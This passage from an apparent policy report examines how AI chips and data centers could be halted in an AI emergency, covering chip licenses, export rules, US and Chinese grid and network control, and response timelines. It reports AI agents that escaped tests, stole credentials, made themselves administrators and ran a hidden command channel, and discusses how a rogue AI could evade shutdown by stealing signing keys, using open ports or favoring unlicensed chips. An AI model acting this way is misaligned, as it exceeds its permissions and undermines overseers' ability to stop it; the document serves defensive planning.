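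Among later designs, those that can be deployed sooner are mostly less resistant to tampering. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed using firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Existing chips could support licenses within a year if they can verify their firmware, prevent a return to older versions and store data securely. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. However, someone with physical access to the chip could attack the hardware.

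*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to the device, which could make verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. In a version that Ansari reviews, the processor sits in a sealed enclosure and can permanently disable the chip if it detects tampering. A single processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole scheme. Nobody has yet worked out how much the chip would slow down if the processor checked all the data going in and out.

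In Ansari's April 2026 ratings of these ideas, "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks using software and response times | Near-term |
| Location checks using tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Counting a chip's operations reliably | Requires R&D |
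| Licenses built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Licenses that a state with physical access can't defeat | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location tracking and hardware-based restrictions their lowest readiness rating, for ideas without a functional prototype. NVIDIA has since shipped software that reports location, but no comparable product enforces a license.

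The harder ratings largely reflect the difficulty of stopping a government or smuggler that has the chips in its own laboratory. Loss of control may be easier to handle. If the chips' owner is honest and the attacker is an AI agent, the firmware-based version might be good enough, provided the agent can't install its own firmware or steal the issuer's signing key.

### How long a license should last

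Suppose every chip has a 14-day license that it renews only at expiry, and the expiry dates are spread evenly across the two weeks. If the issuer refuses all renewals, half the chips stop within seven days and the rest within fourteen.

Shorter licenses would stop chips sooner but need a busier and more reliable issuing service. With one-hour licenses on ten million chips, the service would have to process

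10,000,000 ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 2,800 renewals a second.

If the service failed for an hour, every chip would stop.

| License length | Half the chips stop after | Renewals a second for 10 million chips | Chips stopped by a one-hour failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2,800 | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 116 | 4% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 17 | 0.6% |
| 14 days | 7 days | 8 | 0.3% |

The number of signatures could be much higher, because each security block in Petrie's embedded design requests its own license. Petrie uses 1,000 blocks per chip in one calculation. With that many blocks, 2,800 renewals a second would require 2.8 million signatures a second.

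Large online services sometimes fail for hours. In October 2025, Amazon took five hours and 40 minutes to restore its server leases. If a license service were down for that long, every chip with a one-hour license would stop, as would about 24% of those with one-day licenses. When the service came back, the stopped chips would all request licenses at once, which could overload it and bring it down again.

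Early renewal would prevent most of these accidents. If chips with 14-day licenses renewed every seven days, each would always have at least a week left and would keep running through a failure of a few days. But if renewals were cut off in an emergency, every chip would also keep running for at least a week. Any reserve of license time that protects the owner from an outage gives a rogue system the same amount of extra time.

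Petrie suggests that licenses should last long enough, perhaps days, for people to restore a broken connection, but copying a very large model can take just 21 minutes. Licenses would therefore work best as a backup for stopping chips that other methods had missed, while cloud providers and data center staff dealt with the ones they could reach.

Refusing renewals can also target a rogue system only if responders know which chips it is using. The issuer has a record of the chips but doesn't know what they are running. If nobody could find the rogue system, the issuer would have to refuse every renewal, including those for hospitals and the engineers trying to end the emergency. Petrie raises the possibility of licenses that permit only certain model weights or approved workloads, but leaves this to future work.

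### How long it would take to cover most chips

New chips can carry a license mechanism from the factory, but older ones would keep running without it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has the feature, the share covered after *n* years is

1 − 1/2ⁿ.

Coverage would reach 50% after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, coverage would reach about 81% after two years and 92% after three. These figures ignore the retirement of old chips, which would raise coverage further.

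Licensed chips can begin to replace the existing stock only once they go on sale. The 2024 CNAS proposal estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop the mechanisms, according to Ansari. If they started in January 2027 and the total stock of chips doubled yearly, licensed chips would make up 87.5% of it sometime between mid-2031 and the start of 2034.

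By then, chips that could not be disabled remotely would be a small share of a much larger stock, but still numerous. The chips that existed at the end of 2025 could hold up to a million copies of a trillion-parameter model. Owners often sell used equipment instead of scrapping it, and a rogue system that could choose where to run would favor old chips.

Upgrading existing chips would shorten the wait. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use. The firmware approach could be even quicker. Either way, the chips' owners would have to accept the upgrade, and owners of smuggled chips would presumably refuse.

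The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If one left the feature out, customers who didn't want a license could buy from it instead, which is why CNAS suggested that countries coordinate to put the mechanisms in all cutting-edge chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported chips have gone. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports.

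The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the department would choose which kinds to accept. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, so the law might not require chips to report anything. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an owner could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit.

The bill's supporters and the chip industry disagree about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing,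 and NVIDIA didn't respond to a request for comment. Two weeks later, NVIDIA decided to require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds, which fits Foster's account.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills for the first time. His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach them to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so as of December 4.

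The act would not let anyone disable a chip. It also covers exports, while roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. In an emergency, its main benefit would be better records of who has advanced chips abroad.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further, requiring a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect. Depending on its text, the bill could be the first attempt to put something like the CNAS proposal into American law.

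### The backdoor dispute

Even the prospect of such features has caused trouble for NVIDIA in China. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and claimed that American experts had described NVIDIA's remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and NVIDIA denied that the chip had one.

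The following week, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's behalf that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, and that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit it. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected messages and turned out to have security flaws. He did not object to features such as finding or wiping a lost phone, because those are optional software that the owner controls.

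NVIDIA repeated the denial when it announced its monitoring service in December 2025, saying that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* points out that the company tracks location through software, so the new service did not contradict the denial. NVIDIA now plans to make the software compulsory for some customers, which weakens Reber's distinction between optional and imposed features.

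His argument is strongest against a secret remote-off command. An openly documented license needs no backdoor, because the owner requests each renewal and can see what goes in and out. Owners of isolated data centers may still worry that the roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces the embedded design has to send out could conceal stolen data. Petrie proposes that third parties inspect the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

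A later article, CNAS (2024), gives Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example of hardware control. This part of an iPhone or MacBook allows only legitimate operating software to run, which helps deter theft. The customer gets most of the benefit from that feature, whereas a Chinese company that bought a licensed chip would get little in return for letting a foreign issuer stop the chip from working.

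An operating license can work as a kill switch even if it contains no backdoors. Greater openness may therefore reassure buyers who fear spying, but not those who fear that a foreign government will turn off their computers. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, because whoever controls the licenses gains leverage over every country that depends on the chips. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to resist, because foreign customers may buy chips elsewhere.

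### Who would hold the signing key

Like a developer's shutdown switch, a license service would attract attackers. Anyone who stole the key for a remote-off command could stop every chip that obeyed it. A stolen license key would instead let the thief keep chips running after the issuer had refused to renew their licenses, so a rogue AI would have good reason to want one.

To stop chips under a license scheme, an attacker would have to destroy the signing key or block the issuing service. If every copy of the key were lost, the chips would become permanently useless. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

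A stolen key would also be hard to replace. Petrie wants manufacturers to build the public key into the chip's circuitry so that nobody can tamper with it, but then the issuer can't change it after a theft. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage to one batch.

Proponents' main answer is to divide control of the key. Under a quorum rule, several independent parties have to cooperate to sign a license. Suppose that in a real emergency each party would refuse to sign with probability 0.9. On an ordinary day, each has a 1% chance of failing to sign, and over some longer period each has a 5% chance of losing its part of the key to a thief. If all of these events are independent, the results are:

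| Who has to sign | Chips stop in an emergency | Chips stop by mistake on an ordinary day | A thief can issue licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| All five | 99.999% | 4.9% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five parties is better than relying on a single party in every column. Requiring all five protects best against theft and is most likely to stop the chips in an emergency, but it lets any one party shut down everybody's chips by mistake or as a threat.

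The true figures would be worse, because the parties would not be independent. If they all kept their keys in the same model of secure hardware, one flaw could expose every key. They might also all believe the same false report that an emergency was over.

Sharing control among governments remains an undeveloped idea. Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties jointly approve a training run, and lists unanswered questions about who would sign, how they would manage the keys and what should happen if one of them didn't respond. The last question matters for operating licenses too. If a missing signature counted as approval, an attacker could keep a rogue system running by cutting off the parties that wanted to stop it, but if it counted as refusal, a broken connection could stop chips by accident.

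## State and private control of the levers in the United States and China

No one yet has a single control that could stop the world's AI chips, but companies and governments already hold the other levers, and the United States and China divide them differently. The Chinese state owns the power grid and controls the main telecom carriers, while private companies own most of their American equivalents. This gives the Chinese state an advantage with the blunter levers, such as cutting power or network access. But the levers that can single out one model or one customer are mostly in private hands in both countries, so China could not necessarily halt a dangerous AI system faster.

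### Who holds each lever

"Private" in this table includes companies listed on a stock exchange.

| Lever | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers (private) | Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and other developers (private) |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave (private) | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei (private); the telecom carriers' own clouds (state-controlled) |
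| Site power | Data center operators and landlords (private) | Private operators, the carriers and state-funded computing centers (mixed) |
| Grid | Mostly investor-owned utilities, with some federal, city and cooperative ones (mixed) | State Grid, China Southern Power Grid, Inner Mongolia Power (state-owned) |
| Networks | Lumen, Cogent and other carriers; the cloud companies' backbones (private) | China Telecom, China Unicom, China Mobile (state-controlled) |
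| Chips | NVIDIA, Google, AMD (private), under federal export rules | Huawei and other designers (private); SMIC, the main manufacturer (mixed) |

The companies in the last row decide who gets chips. They can't switch off the chips they have already sold.

### American utilities and the exception in Memphis

The United States had 3,371 electricity providers in 2024, according to the *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026) from APPA, the trade association for publicly owned utilities. Only 174 were investor-owned, but they served 66.2% of customers. The 1,998 public utilities, many of them tiny, served 15.0%, and the 859 cooperatives served 13.2%.

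To cut power to one known data center, responders need only the utility whose wires reach it. That utility may not be the company that sells the power. About 17.5 million customers buy electricity from another supplier and have an investor-owned utility only deliver it. The supplier may have no breaker to open. The number of utilities matters more if officials want to disconnect many sites at once.

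SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis gets its grid power from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the city-owned Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which TVA also supplies.

TVA is federally owned but has not been able to choose its customers. In November 2024, its board approved the Memphis utility's request to supply xAI, as SpaceX's AI division was then called. Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said TVA had an "obligation to serve" and could set conditions but not refuse, according to LPM (2024). One condition was that xAI reduce its load during peak demand.

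TVA has since become a direct supplier. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 megawatts for an affiliate of the company on August 20. The Memphis utility was then supplying less than 160 megawatts to the company's two campuses in the area. On November 29, Elon Musk said a 500-kilovolt connection to TVA would provide almost another gigawatt. The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported the next day that the connection was in place, though TVA had not confirmed Musk's figure.

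A federal agency can therefore cut off much of the site's grid power, which gives Washington an unusually direct lever over a private AI company. But the site also has batteries and a nearby gas plant permitted for 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts, so officials would also need SpaceX or its gas supplier to cooperate in order to stop all the machines.

### China's grid, carriers and clouds

Three state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid. State Grid covers most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid covers five southern provinces. Inner Mongolia Power, which the regional government owns, covers western Inner Mongolia, including Huawei's data center in Horinger. An official in Beijing who wanted to disconnect fifty data centers would need the cooperation of at most three companies, whereas an official in Washington might need that of dozens. In either country, backup batteries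 and generators could keep the data centers running after they were disconnected from the grid.

The state also controls China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, although their listed subsidiaries have outside shareholders. Rules dating from 1996 require internet traffic crossing the border to use international channels provided by the state telecom network. The main gateways are in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Google, by contrast, connects directly to thousands of other networks.

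China's Cybersecurity Law gives the government a legal basis for using these gateways and the domestic network in an emergency. It allows temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area with the State Council's approval. Even before the law existed, the government kept most of Xinjiang off the internet for about ten months after riots in Ürümqi in July 2009.

Ownership of cloud computing is more mixed. Alibaba and Tencent have private and foreign shareholders, ByteDance is privately held, and Huawei says its employees own it. All three carriers also run clouds, and China Telecom's is among the country's largest. The state has some influence inside the private companies too. In 2021, for instance, a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

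That influence would make it hard for a Chinese cloud company to refuse an order. Officials would still need the company's engineers to work out which account and servers were running the dangerous model, as they would in the United States.

Since 2022, the Chinese government has also steered new data centers toward eight regional hubs under a national plan. One of the hubs includes Horinger. This concentration makes the data centers easier to find. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, which fits its suspicion that NVIDIA's products contain backdoors. The United States would therefore find it especially hard to use chip licenses to halt computing in the data centers that Beijing controls most directly.

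In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public have to register with the internet regulator, so officials have a list of services and contacts. The country's general emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks the government should prepare for. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) describes a later plan whose stated tasks are workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief. Such plans can specify who takes charge, but officials would still need technical staff who can find and stop a model.

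Other Chinese policy may make a halt harder. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), a plan to speed up the use of AI across the economy, favors more computing power and a flourishing open-source AI ecosystem. Such an ecosystem would mean more copies of models that no developer can withdraw.

### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already tried to stop one kind of computing nationwide: Bitcoin mining, in which specialized machines make enormous numbers of guesses in a competition for new coins. China had about half of the world's mining capacity before the ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share was already declining sharply by then, so the ban does not explain all of the fall that followed.

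On May 21, 2021, a State Council committee called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Provincial governments carried it out by withdrawing approval for mines and cutting off their electricity. On June 18, for example, Sichuan told power companies to disconnect 26 suspected mines within two days.

The world's Bitcoin mining capacity fell to a low of 57.47 exahashes a second on June 27, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). That was 30% of the level in late December, when mining had almost recovered from China's ban. Losing China's half would not explain such a large drop, so either its true share was bigger or the estimate for that day was too low.

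| Country | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 50% | 0% reported | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

The pre-ban figures for the other three countries are from the end of April, and Rauchs reported them with the August figures. Many miners moved abroad, especially to the United States and Kazakhstan. Some in Kazakhstan soon had to stop again because of power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown.

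China's reported share stayed at zero for July and August, then jumped to 22.3% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. They think it more likely that many Chinese miners had never stopped mining. Their location data comes from mining pools, which are groups of miners that share their winnings. Miners can fake their location by connecting through a server in another country. Many probably did this at first and stopped once they felt safer.

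A large amount survived. The world total in January 2021 was about 149 exahashes a second, so China's half would have been about 75. The 30.47 recorded in September was about 40% of that. By January 2022, China's total had grown to nearly 40 exahashes a second, although its share of the world total had slipped slightly.

Underground miners spread their machines over many small sites and used off-grid electricity, so state ownership of the grid was little help against them.

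Some Chinese officials protected cryptocurrency miners. In 2023, a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had abused his power by helping a cryptocurrency mining company get subsidies and electricity. A city that earns money from a data center might similarly be slow to tell Beijing about a problem there.

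A big AI data center is much easier to find than a warehouse of mining machines, and its owner may be as eager as the government to stop an AI system that is out of control, whereas miners had a strong financial reason to cheat. But a server that can hold a trillion-parameter model draws only about as much power as four or five typical mining machines, at a little over 3 kilowatts each, so anyone who could hide a small mine could hide several copies of such a model.

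The ban also took weeks. Miners leaving China had to pack and ship their machines, and the world's mining capacity took about six months to recover. An AI system only has to send a file to machines already running elsewhere.

### The firewall cut of August 2025

The Great Firewall, which censors traffic between China and the rest of the world, provides a test of the network lever. On August 20, 2025, starting at about 00:34 Beijing time, it broke encrypted web connections across the border for about 74 minutes. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) reports measurements taken inside and outside the country during the disruption.

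When a program opens a connection, it specifies a numbered port that indicates the type of service requested. Encrypted web pages usually use port 443. The firewall sent forged "reset" messages to computers that tried to connect to any site on this port, so each side dropped the connection as if the other had refused or ended it. The cut blocked most foreign websites and disrupted services that depend on servers abroad, including some of Apple's and Tesla's, according to TechRadar's *China cut itself off from the global internet for an hour*.

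Wu found that other common ports still worked, including port 22, which engineers use to control servers remotely and copy files. An AI system with access to a server abroad could have sent its weights through port 22 without interruption. At 10 gigabits per second, it could have sent Kimi K3's weights three times before the cut ended. Forged resets also work only if the receiving computer acts on them, and two programs that ignore them can sometimes keep exchanging data.

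Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether the cut was deliberate. The forged messages didn't match those of any known firewall device, so Wu suspects either new equipment or a misconfigured existing device. The cut happened while most people in China were asleep, which is consistent with either a test or a mistake during overnight maintenance.

The episode is good evidence that China can break one kind of connection across its whole border without help from foreign networks. It is much weaker evidence that China could isolate an AI system, because the cut covered only one port and did not affect domestic traffic.

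### Chinese computing outside China

Beijing's control over power grids and networks ends at the border, but Chinese companies do much of their computing abroad. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest models in Southeast Asia to get access to NVIDIA's chips, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025). Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

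On November 19, 2026, the US government brought remote access to advanced chips under its export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm adds that the rule also covers later changes in how the chips' owner uses them, even if the owner had no part in the original sale.

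The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. One of NVIDIA's B200 chips scores about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips.

| Chinese tenant | Host | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | A data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | 7 |
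| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 45 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s (planned) | 108 |

The Carnegie Endowment describes the INF Tech and Tencent deals. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports the ByteDance plan, citing the Wall Street Journal. At the time, Aolani was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware. If it completes the plan, the three deals will total about 133,000 H100e, roughly an eighth of what all Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025.

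If ByteDance lost control of an AI system on the Malaysian machines, Beijing could order the company to stop it, and ByteDance could try to end its jobs there. If that failed, the next levers would belong to Aolani, whoever runs the building, and the local utility and network providers. Beijing would have to ask them, or Malaysia's government, for help.

Closing China's own gateways could make matters worse. ByteDance's engineers in China would lose their connection to the machines they use abroad, which would keep running and stay connected to everyone else. The closure might not interrupt a training run either. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried their training data to Malaysia on hard drives and rented servers there.

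Washington has more influence over these sites than Beijing does, but the new rule does not let it shut them down. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is to their supply of new chips. A tenant could stay just below the threshold and still have room for about 40 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

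The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The chips that run TikTok's video recommendations could also run a language model. Stan adds that Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, such as by restricting imports from them. Over several months, that could persuade a government to enforce the rule, but it would be of little use in an emergency.

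Chinese companies expected restrictions. A few days before the rule came out, they were trying to rent more NVIDIA-powered capacity abroad, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The rule may reduce what they rent abroad over time, or it may push more of them toward smuggled chips. The Decoder cites a report from late 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training AI on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Chinese government may know where smuggled chips are even if American customs officials do not, and if it does, it can cut power to them as it can to other chips.

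### Whether state ownership makes a halt faster

China could probably cut off a region or a large number of sites faster than the United States could. Its government owns or controls the few companies that would have to act, and has practiced giving such orders. No American official has comparable control over the domestic network.

The advantage is much less clear if officials want to stop one named model. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 order within a few hours, and Chinese developers can also act quickly when they have time to prepare. In June 2025, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies turned off photo recognition in their chatbots during the hours of the national university entrance exam to prevent cheating. That was a planned change to one feature, but it suggests several Chinese companies could restrict their models at the same time.

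Ownership may matter more when a company resists. Holding out for hours, as Anthropic did before the June order arrived, would be riskier for a Chinese company. A dispute can be useful if the government is wrong about the danger, but otherwise it delays the response.

Private companies can also act before any government does, as McColo's transit providers did in 2008. In early November 2026, before the new export rule, NVIDIA reportedly told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). NVIDIA was presumably trying to head off tighter regulation, so the demand was not entirely voluntary.

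American companies also have more power than Chinese companies to cut off services abroad. Microsoft, for example, suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara. The Carnegie Endowment reports that American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Southeast Asia. Alibaba and Tencent also sell cloud services abroad and could suspend customers there, but Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power.

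The US government can use American companies' market position to pressure foreign companies. In 2024, it forced G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, according to The Decoder. G42 agreed in order to keep its access to NVIDIA's chips and secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. A foreign data center that needs American chips has a similar reason to cooperate if the US government asks for help with a rogue system, even if the tenant running it is Chinese.

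## How long a halt takes and in what order to use the levers

Pulling a lever (executing) is often the quickest part of a halt. Before that, somebody has to notice that a system is out of control (detecting), find the machines and accounts it is using (locating) and get permission to act (deciding).

### How long each lever takes

These times run from the order to its effect. They come mostly from past cases and accidents, few of which involved AI.

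| Lever | Time to take effect | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Hours, for the 22 administrator accounts that agents created at OpenAI | Unknown accounts, or a stolen key that can make new credentials |
| Withdrawing a hosted model | About 3.5 hours at Anthropic and 4 at its reseller AWS | A developer or reseller that refuses |
| Suspending a cloud account | Minutes | A fault in the provider's own software, which lasted over five hours at AWS in 2025 |
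| Closing a site's network ports | Seconds | Staff who can't reach the routers |
| Withdrawing a site's routes | 2 to 10 minutes | Stuck routes, which can last for hours |
| Disconnection by outside networks | 1 to 15 days in past cases | Any company that keeps carrying the traffic |
| Cutting power from inside the site | Up to about 5 minutes | Generators that start automatically |
| Cutting grid power | Immediate without backup; about 2 days with full diesel tanks | Fuel deliveries |
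| Cutting off a country | 78 minutes in Egypt, 2 hours 15 minutes in Iran | Private links and satellites |
| Refusing chip licenses (proposed) | 7 days for half the chips and 14 for the rest, with 14-day licenses | A stolen signing key |

The people who run the machines control most of the quick levers. Outsiders have slower ones, so if the operator refuses to act, a halt that would have taken minutes can take days.

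### Where the time went in 2026

Two cases from the summer of 2026 have detailed enough timelines to divide into stages.

| Stage | OpenAI's research model, July | Anthropic's two models, June |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 11 days 12 hours, from the agents' first internet access that month to the alert | Amazon's researchers had already found the problem |
| Locating | 5 hours 34 minutes, including the decision | None, because officials named the models |
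| Deciding | Included above | 4 hours 21 minutes, from the government's call to its letter |
| Executing | About 10 days, from the first stop to the last version | 3 hours 29 minutes, from the letter to the public notice |

Detection took longest at OpenAI. Staff spent much of the ten days listed as execution still locating versions of the model, which they had to find before they could shut them down. If the delay is measured from the June 27 alert instead, the decision not to stop the tests delayed the halt by 22 days.

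Agents also did harm in the five and a half hours between the July 19 alert and the first stop. According to OpenAI, they read 956 secrets from a store of cloud credentials, took full control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. They solved a test problem at 17:34 UTC, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

OpenAI identified the victim partly by luck. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, then learned that it had already done so because an attacker had used them.

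It is harder to tell how much of Hugging Face's delay was spent detecting the attack and how much was spent stopping it. Agents first ran their own commands on its servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action came 46 hours later, after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The Wall Street Journal's reporting implies that the company detected the attack that Saturday and took two days to end it. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, says the attack was detected "earlier this week", which suggests that detection took up most of the delay. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

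Detection can take far longer when an attack fails. AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website on May 28 and June 9, and the research lab Transluce reported the attempts to the government on September 28 (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to any company.

In July, better monitoring would have saved days, but a faster switch would have saved little time because most of the delay came before anyone tried to use one. In June, an agreed procedure for the government's request would have been the useful preparation. Rehearsals can help with that stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which a simulated US National Security Council committee had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

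### Which lever to use first

If a system might copy itself, cutting the network is usually the best first step, because a very large model's weights can be copied out in about 21 minutes. Before cutting it, operators should try to get somebody into the building, in case they lock themselves out as Facebook did. But if the weights are already being copied out, waiting an hour for an electrician would be worse than a lockout.

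Cutting the power first can destroy evidence. An agent's instructions, recent messages and stolen passwords may exist only in memory, and they could show where other copies of the agent are. In July, OpenAI's responders preserved the files that agents had left on another company's storage service before deleting them from it. The files included the Hugging Face credentials, so deleting them immediately might have hidden the connection between the two incidents.

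Saving memory need not take long. Copying all 1,440 GB of accelerator memory from one of NVIDIA's DGX B200 servers over a 10-gigabit link inside the site would take

1,440 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second ≈ 1,150 seconds,

or about 19 minutes, if responders have tools that can read it. They can usually spare that time once the site is isolated, unless the system can do harm inside the building.

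A power cut can also shift the system to another site. Large online services run at several sites, and their software automatically sends requests to another site when one fails. It may start extra copies of the model there to handle the load. An emergency shutdown triggers this failover just as an accidental outage does, so the developer or cloud provider has to turn it off before anyone cuts the power.

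Revoking one credential leaves the others usable. An agent created an administrator account at OpenAI at 16:48 UTC on July 19, and responders didn't delete it until 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the tests.

Many systems accept any access token with a valid digital signature, so anyone who steals the signing key can make as many tokens as they like. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a file cache, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Revoking their tokens would have done little until OpenAI replaced the key.

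For a known site with a cooperative operator, these constraints suggest the following order:

1. Turn off failover and the automatic replacement of machines, and send someone to the power controls.
2. Close the outside network connections, and revoke credentials and replace signing keys at the same time.
3. Copy the memory of the affected machines.
4. Stop the machines and lock the stored weights.
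5. Cut the power, including backup power, to any machine that will not stop.

If a copy of the AI is already being transferred out, the second step should come first. If the operator refuses to help, outsiders may be able to cut only the network connection and grid power. They should still cut the network first, because backup power could keep the machines running for days.

### One lever at a time or all at once

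Suppose an agent holds 20 credentials and responders revoke one every five minutes. The last credential works for 100 minutes, long enough to send out four copies of Kimi K3's weights at 10 gigabits per second. If the responders instead prepare for 100 minutes and then revoke all 20 at once, every credential works until then and the agent can send the same four copies.

The advantage of acting all at once is surprise, since an agent that sees its first credential fail can create others or move to another machine. The agents in the July attack could have reacted quickly, because they controlled Hugging Face's servers through a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, and they shared credentials with one another on a message board. If a system doesn't notice or react, revoking credentials as responders find them is better, because each revocation immediately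 removes some of its access.

Closing the network ports first avoids much of this dilemma, because it takes seconds and blocks outside access for every credential at once. Responders can then work through the list with less urgency.

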